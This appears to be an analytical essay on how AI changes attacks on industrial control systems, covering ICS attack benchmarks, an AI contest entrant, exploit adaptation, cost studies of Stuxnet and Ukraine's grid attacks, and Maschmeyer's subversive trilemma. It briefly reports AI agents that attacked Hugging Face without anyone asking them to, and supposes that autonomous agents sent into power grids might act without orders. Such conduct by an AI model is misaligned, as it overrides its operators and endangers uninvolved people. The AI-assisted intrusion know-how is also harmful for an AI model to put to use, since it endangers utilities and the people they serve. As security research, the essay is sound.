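CritBench uses imitation devices with no electricity, so a model succeeds in opening a breaker if the device records it as open. This corresponds roughly to changing a value that the process uses on PLCBench's scale, and CritBench has no equivalent of the stages where PLCBench's weaker models lost most of their remaining attempts. It also doesn't test whether the rest of the grid would carry the load or a neighbouring relay would react. The attackers who cut power to Kyiv in 2016 could open breakers too, but power returned in an hour.

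### An AI entrant in a contest for people

The security company Dragos runs an annual contest in industrial cybersecurity. In October 2025, more than 1,000 teams had 48 hours to solve 34 challenges. One entrant was an AI system called CAI. Its developer, Alias Robotics, describes the result in *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025).

CAI solved 32 of the challenges and finished sixth. It briefly led the contest after seven hours, but solved nothing after the first 24 hours because its developers chose to stop it then. The three best human teams solved 33. CAI missed one challenge that those teams also failed, and a 1,000-point software analysis challenge that only those three teams solved. Its most visible defeat by human experts therefore came in work close to coding rather than in work specific to industrial equipment.

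Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues emphasise that CAI collected its first 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of the top five teams. The best people were closer than that average suggests, since one human team reached 10,000 points only ten minutes after CAI.

People fetched the challenges for CAI, submitted its answers and occasionally gave it minor hints. It also used every official hint, which lost it some points. The developers were reporting on their own product, but readers can check the number of challenges it solved against the contest's scoreboard.

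In most of the challenges, contestants examined evidence such as event logs, recorded traffic from industrial networks and suspicious programs. Defenders do this work after an attack, but it also helps an attacker who has to make sense of a plant's stolen files. No contestant had to control a pump, so a high rank shows that an AI system can read industrial data, not that it can predict how a plant will behave.

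### Adapting exploits and planning attacks

In work reported in September 2026, the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an exploit from one WAGO controller to another, with people doing part of the work. Controllers from one manufacturer often share software, so adapting an exploit mostly means finding the differences between two versions of a program, and progress in coding should help directly with that. A working exploit gives the attacker access to the controller, which the agents in PLCBench had from the start.

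Frenos, another security vendor, published a study in October 2026 with 16,980 tests of planning. Some of the plans assumed access that the attacker didn't have, so they skipped the difficult part of an attack. The large number of tests doesn't correct for this, because thousands of plans can share the same false assumption. An agent working on a live system would discover the mistake when its first command failed, but a person who read the plan without testing it might not.

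### Results from newer models

By autumn 2026 the best models were considerably stronger than GPT 5.5 at general hacking. Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra included attacks on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 39% of the challenges Irregular rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found previously unknown flaws in targets including a widely used database system and a mobile device. Irregular reported no results on industrial processes, so its assessment doesn't show how much better Astra would be at controlling one.

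PLCBench might not reveal much about a model's understanding of physical processes either. GPT 5.5 already reached the harmful state in 38 of the 40 attempts in which it had changed a relevant value, so a stronger model could improve on only two of them. Nearly all the remaining room for improvement is in communicating with the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers, where Astra's advantage in software should help. A perfect score would therefore be good evidence that protocols were no longer an obstacle, but weak evidence of any advance in understanding physical processes.

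### The engineering barrier

Practitioners at S4x26, a 2026 industrial security conference, argued that AI speeds up the writing of industrial malware, but that attackers still need an engineer's knowledge of what the plant will do.

ZionSiphon supports the argument, and nothing in the Monterrey intrusion contradicts it. The weaker models' results in PLCBench also fit it. These models could change values almost at will on the two easier makes of controller, but they succeeded in only 3 of 24 attempts on the four linked tanks.

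GPT 5.5's result is a serious problem for the argument in its general form. Nobody gave the model the equations of the four tanks or the control program, but by experimenting it still reached a state that required balancing several levels against each other. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a capable agent can now partly recover, during the attack, the knowledge of the target that an attacker previously needed beforehand. Their results support this conclusion for small, fast processes with good feedback and nobody watching.

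The practitioners' argument is stronger for plants where experiments are slow, visible or dangerous. Engineers learn such a plant from drawings, calculations and years of operation, because they can't risk disrupting it to see how it responds. An attacker has the same problem, as the Triton attackers found. A model could avoid this by building its own simulation of the plant and experimenting on that. Much of the engineering would then become software work again, but the simulation would only be as good as the drawings and measurements used to build it.

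A fairer test of the engineering barrier would include a real controller, a tank that takes an hour to fill, an operator who occasionally looks at the screen, and a float switch that isn't mentioned in any file. The agent would also have to work out which state would do harm. GPT 5.5's 79% would probably fall a lot under those conditions, though PLCBench can't show how far.

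## What else stands between a successful intrusion and lasting power?

An AI attacker that flooded a slow tank while an operator was watching would still have flooded only one tank, and only once. Lasting power over a town's water also takes equipment to practise on, servers, money, months inside the network, and an organisation that decides what the attack is for. Governments have paid for these things for decades, and several scholars have studied the results.

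### What a military cyber force is made of

By 2022 more than 40 states had publicly set up some kind of military cyber command. Only a few of them, such as the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, actively carry out operations, according to Nakayama's (2023) review of *No Shortcuts* (2022), a book by the security researcher Max Smeets. The book explains why the others struggle. Smeets divides what a cyber force needs into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisational structure, and he thinks people matter most.

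Many of these people never write any code. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets 2022), an essay based on the book, lists developers, operators and testers, but also staff who register accounts, "targeteers" who propose targets and estimate collateral damage, lawyers, linguists, and analysts who can predict how people in the target network will react. Strategists have to connect the attack to a purpose. For example, American forces could wipe an Iranian oil company's server without changing Iran's foreign policy.

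AI could do a lot of this work, including the parts that aren't programming. Language models can translate, fill in forms and draft legal assessments, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated through a message board. But somebody still has to choose the goal and take responsibility for the consequences. Some attackers also need fewer staff. According to an American University review of the book, states with stronger legal and moral constraints tend to prefer operations against one chosen target, which require custom tools and care to limit collateral damage. A criminal who doesn't care about collateral damage can skip that work, with or without AI.

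Smeets thinks people exaggerate the importance of zero-day exploits. He quotes Rob Joyce, who then led the hacking unit of America's National Security Agency, as saying that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. If so, AI's growing skill at finding unknown flaws helps well-funded states less than it might seem, because they already had other ways in. It may help a small group more, since it can't keep trying for a year.

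Attackers need money as well as labour for their infrastructure, which includes servers, domain names and e-mail accounts. They generally have to abandon it after a failed operation. Fancy Bear, a Russian hacking group, spent more than $95,000 on infrastructure for its operations against people involved in the 2016 American presidential election. An AI system can set up and run the servers, but the attacker still has to pay for them or break into someone else's.

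Testing is another expense. Smeets quotes the security expert Dan Geer, who thinks that knowing what a tool will encounter, and how to cope with it, is harder than finding the flaw. Military forces generally want a cyber range that they can adapt to a particular target. AI can build the simulated office computers for such a range, but for an industrial target the attacker may also need real machinery. A small water utility's controller is an ordinary commercial product, so a copy is easy to get, but a uranium enrichment plant is much harder to copy.

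### What Stuxnet cost, and whom

Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) uses Stuxnet to test many officials' belief that attack is cheaper than defence in cyberspace. She argues that the comparison should include benefits as well as costs, so attackers have the advantage if their benefits minus their costs exceed the defenders' benefits minus theirs.

Her policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran, and delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months. The main expense was intelligence. Engineers pass on much of what they know about a plant without writing it down, so the attackers needed human spies as well as stolen files. Smeets mentions one of these spies, a Dutch agent who posed as a mechanic and helped collect information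 about the centrifuges.

Slayton also concludes that skilled labour made up most of the costs on both sides, and AI may make that labour much cheaper. She names the hackers who find and exploit flaws, the administrators who defend the systems, and the nuclear engineers who understand enrichment. AI could take over most of the hackers' work and a growing part of the engineers', but it couldn't pose as a mechanic.

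Cheaper labour doesn't necessarily favour the attacker. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack on a plant costs 100, of which 60 is skilled labour and 40 is spies and test equipment. Defending the plant costs 50, of which 45 is labour. If AI makes labour 90% cheaper for both sides, the attack costs 46 and the defence 9.5. The attack then costs almost five times as much as the defence, up from twice as much. But if only the attacker uses AI, the costs are 46 and 50, and the attacker's disadvantage is gone. The result depends on how quickly defenders adopt AI, and small water utilities rarely adopt new technology quickly.

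Brandon Valeriano, a political scientist who reviewed Slayton's article, doubts that Stuxnet is a good basis for general conclusions. In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* (2017), he calls the case a likely outlier because the Iranian plant was hardened and isolated. An attack on a utility with a default password would cost far less. Slayton warns that a high price won't stop a determined government, since both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at much more than they spent on Stuxnet.

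### Why strong states benefit most

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that cyber capabilities slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones, because turning access into a working weapon is complicated, even though a computer costs less than a fighter jet. He also thinks these weapons are most attractive when deterrence works, meaning that fear of retaliation already keeps the two sides from fighting openly.

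If AI replaces programmers, weak attackers gain most, because strong states already employ good programmers. Strong states would keep their other advantages, including spies, test plants and enough military power to make an enemy hesitate before retaliating. Even so, they can face retaliation. According to a commentary from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, Stuxnet led Iran to attack American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco. A criminal group or a small state may be much less able to survive retaliation, and better software doesn't protect it from arrests or air strikes.

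Strong states can also sustain their efforts for a long time. According to the Hertie School, Lindsay presented Stuxnet in a later talk as one of many secret campaigns over two decades. An organisation that lasts that long can reuse its informants and test equipment, so a newcomer with an equally good AI would start far behind.

| What the attacker pays for | What AI could do | What AI can't supply |
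|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Find flaws, write tools and run them | A way into a target with no usable flaw |
| Servers and accounts | Set them up and manage them | The money to rent them |
| Testing | Simulate computers and analyse the results | Machinery like the target's |
| Intelligence about the plant | Read stolen drawings and programs | A person inside, and facts that nobody wrote down |
| Organisation | Translate, plan and coordinate | Authority, and protection from retaliation |

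### The subversive trilemma

Lennart Maschmeyer, also a researcher at ETH Zurich, thinks attackers face a trade-off that money alone doesn't remove. His paper *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) compares hackers to spies who infiltrate an institution. Both secretly use the victim's own system against it, and usually fail if the victim notices too soon. A general can continue an invasion after losing the element of surprise, but a victim who discovers a hacker can delete the malware and repair the flaw.

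He argues that attackers want three things, and that improving one tends to make the others worse:

- Speed is how quickly the operation goes from its start to its effect. Attackers who hurry learn less about the target and make more mistakes.
- Intensity is how badly the attack affects each victim, and how many victims it affects. More sensitive targets take longer to prepare, and more victims means more people who might notice.
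- Control is how well the attackers command the system and limit the effect to what they intended. It requires careful study, which takes time, and often a smaller attack.

Maschmeyer tested the theory on five operations against Ukraine that investigators attribute to Russia.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
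| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power | Staff restored it by hand within six hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | About 200 megawatts lost in Kyiv | Staff restored it in 75 minutes, and the attempt to damage equipment failed |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | An estimated 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | It spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 victims | It spread no further than intended |

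NotPetya was malware that spread by itself and permanently destroyed data. The attackers hid it in an update to popular Ukrainian accounting software. It reduced Ukraine's economic output for 2017 by about 0.5%, and Maschmeyer considers it the only one of the five operations that measurably changed the balance of power. But it also hit Russia's state oil company and brought American sanctions on Russia, and Ukraine kept moving closer to the European Union. The same group reused much of the code in BadRabbit but controlled its spread, and the effects were too small to matter.

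The five cases fit the theory, but they are a small sample from one conflict, and one group carried out four of them. The 31 months for the second attack on the grid include the 19 months before the first, so the longer figure doesn't mean the attackers started over and worked more slowly. NotPetya's makers got speed and scale by giving up control, and an attacker who doesn't mind hurting bystanders may readily do the same.

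Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, objects that calling cyber operations of limited use ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replies that the trade-off applies wherever attackers depend on secret exploitation, so their operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. This matters for claims about AI and power because taking control of a country's infrastructure would be about as important a goal as an attacker could have.

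### Whether machine speed loosens the trade-off

The first attack on Ukraine's grid suggests where AI would save time. The attackers sent their phishing e-mails in May 2014. They needed about five months to find a way from the office computers into the control systems, and another fourteen to learn how to operate the equipment. The best models of 2026 can cross a practice network in hours, so the first stage could be much shorter. The second could be shorter too, if the attackers were studying manuals and screens during those months rather than waiting to see how the grid behaved in winter.

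Speed also makes a large attack easier to hide. Suppose an attacker is inside 50 utilities, and each has an independent 2% chance per week of noticing and warning the others. The chance that none has noticed is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, after one week and less than 2% after four. If AI agents can finish all 50 intrusions in a day, the chance that none has noticed by then is about 87%. This assumes that working faster doesn't attract more attention per day, which is doubtful because AI attackers set off thousands of alerts in tests.

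Maschmeyer allows that an operation can be fast, intense and controlled at once if the attackers are exceptionally skilled and lucky. AI can make skill easier to obtain, and many attempts can make up for having only ordinary luck, but only if the attackers don't need to reach a particular victim.

The effect on control is harder to predict. NotPetya followed fixed rules that didn't distinguish a Ukrainian bank from a Russian oil company. An AI agent could examine each network, decide whether it had reached an intended victim, and leave if it hadn't. Maschmeyer, writing before such agents existed, expected AI to help attackers control large operations but also to help defenders detect them, so he thought the trilemma would remain.

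Maschmeyer points out that spies sometimes behave erratically or defect under pressure, a risk that a simple virus doesn't pose in quite the same way. An AI agent that makes its own decisions is more like a spy in this respect, so using agents may bring the risk back. The agents at Hugging Face attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack. A government that sent thousands of such agents into foreign power grids would have to worry that they might also act without its orders.

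### What cheap intrusions do to the cost argument

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, a hundred intrusions would cost $16,800, less than a fifth of what Fancy Bear spent on infrastructure. Real intrusions would cost more, because the attacker also has to get in and stay hidden. Still, hackers' wages may soon be a minor expense in attacks on office networks.

This weakens the cost argument most for breaking into information systems, which Slayton already accepts can be cheap. Her case rests on physical effects, which also take informants and equipment. An attacker who saves on hacking can spend more on those, but they don't get cheaper. Attackers can also now afford intrusions that used to be worth too little to attempt, such as one at a utility with 1,700 customers, and decide later which are useful.

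Defenders benefit from cheap labour too. They can examine all of their own systems openly, while an attacker can only examine the systems they can reach. A $168 test of the small water utility's network would probably find problems worth repairing. But the utility also needs somebody to read the results and replace the old firewall, and the $168 doesn't cover that.

### The 2015 blackout in Ukraine

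In the first grid attack, at 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, the attackers remotely opened breakers at about thirty substations of three Ukrainian power companies. At the same time, they flooded the companies' support lines with calls. Ninety minutes later, they tried to delete the data on the affected computers so that staff couldn't use them to restore power.

The equipment dated from Soviet times and staff could still operate it by hand, so they restored power within six hours. Maschmeyer calculates that the outage affected less than 1% of Ukraine's people and about 0.015% of the electricity the country used that day. Few local news outlets covered it, and none put it on the front page.

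Once the workers had switched to manual control, any commands the attackers sent no longer mattered. By deleting the data, the attackers had probably also destroyed some of their own footholds. The victims also learned from the attack. When the group attacked the grid in Kyiv a year later with more advanced malware, the operators switched to manual control and restored power in 75 minutes.

The attackers had also been lucky to get that far, because all of the affected companies had discovered the break-in months earlier and none had acted on it. AI attackers may not always find victims this slow to respond, although Braham and its neighbours suggest that careless ones are still common.

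Redundancy gives operators time to make repairs. The small town's tank holds 150,000 litres when the water is at 3 metres. If an attacker stops the pump and the town keeps using 10 litres a second, the tank will empty in 4 hours and 10 minutes. If an operator starts the pump by hand within two hours, nobody in town will notice. A six-hour stoppage would leave the taps dry for almost two hours. A larger tank or a second well could prevent that, however good the attacker's code was.

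Manual control may become less reliable as a fallback. Newer equipment may lack manual controls, and a utility that has relied on automation for twenty years may have no one who remembers how to run the plant without it.

### From an outage to leverage

An attacker has leverage when the threat of an attack makes the victim do something it otherwise wouldn't. Causing a blackout doesn't by itself give the attacker that leverage. According to a Cato Institute analysis, the United States used cyber operations against North Korea's missile programme but didn't stop the country from developing its weapons. Valeriano reports that serious cyber operations meant to force a change of behaviour are rare and work less well than other kinds of pressure.

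One obstacle is that attackers can't easily make a credible threat while keeping their access secret. If they want a government to believe that they can switch off its water, they have to offer some proof. A password for a particular plant would be convincing, but it would also tell the defenders where to look. If the attackers protect their access by giving only a vague warning, the government may think they are bluffing. Russia never acknowledged the attacks on Ukraine's grid, and analysts still disagree about whether it meant to warn Ukraine, warn the United States or send no message.

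Ransomware avoids this problem. Its operators encrypt the victim's files and demand payment for the key, which they can still sell after the victim discovers them. Maschmeyer treats ransomware as an exception to his trilemma but thinks it matters little in conflicts between states. It matters more if the attacker is a criminal or an AI system that needs money. Physical equipment is harder to hold to ransom. The attackers at the smaller Polish heat and power plant set passwords on the controllers, but staff reset them and reloaded the programs.

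### Many weak utilities at once

Attacks on utilities could be more serious when they hit many at once. A single utility recovers quickly partly because it can get help, and a large attack could use up that help. Suppose 40 small utilities each need a specialist crew to rebuild their controllers, each job takes two days, and the region has four crews. A utility attacked alone would wait two days, but if all 40 were attacked together, the last would wait 20. These numbers are invented, but the July 2026 attacks on more than 100 American water systems show that attackers can already reach that many utilities. Most of the disruptions reported in those attacks were short because staff could bypass the controllers, so restoring service didn't have to wait for specialists.

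Published estimates of how long a coordinated attack would last are hard to apply. Dragos thought the malware from the 2016 attack could cause a few days of outages if used against several electrical sites at once, and that damaging equipment with it on a large scale would be very difficult. This concerns one piece of malware and the power grid, so it's a poor guide to how long a hundred towns might go without water, or to what an attacker with better tools could do.

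Repairing or replacing broken equipment can take much longer than restarting a stopped process. Manufacturers often build large power transformers to order, and delivery can take a year or more. The attackers in Kyiv may have hoped to cause such damage. If they had succeeded, manual control would have helped only where other equipment could carry the load. But causing this damage requires an understanding of the physical process, which coding skill alone doesn't provide.

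A threat may also work without an attack. The political scientist Joseph Nye suggested, in a passage Maschmeyer quotes, that Russia was "reminding Ukraine of its vulnerability". A government that believes an enemy could cut off its cities' water might avoid a confrontation, and outsiders might never learn why. Studies of past attacks would miss such cases, so they probably understate how much leverage attackers can get. It's hard to tell by how much, because governments also back down for many other reasons.

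If AI makes intrusions easy, such threats might become more credible, because attackers who can break into new utilities every week don't need to keep their access to any one of them secret. They can demonstrate their power in one town, lose that access, and still threaten the next. Their leverage lasts as long as there are enough weak targets, and it shrinks each time a utility takes its controllers off the internet or makes sure someone on the night shift can run the pump by hand.
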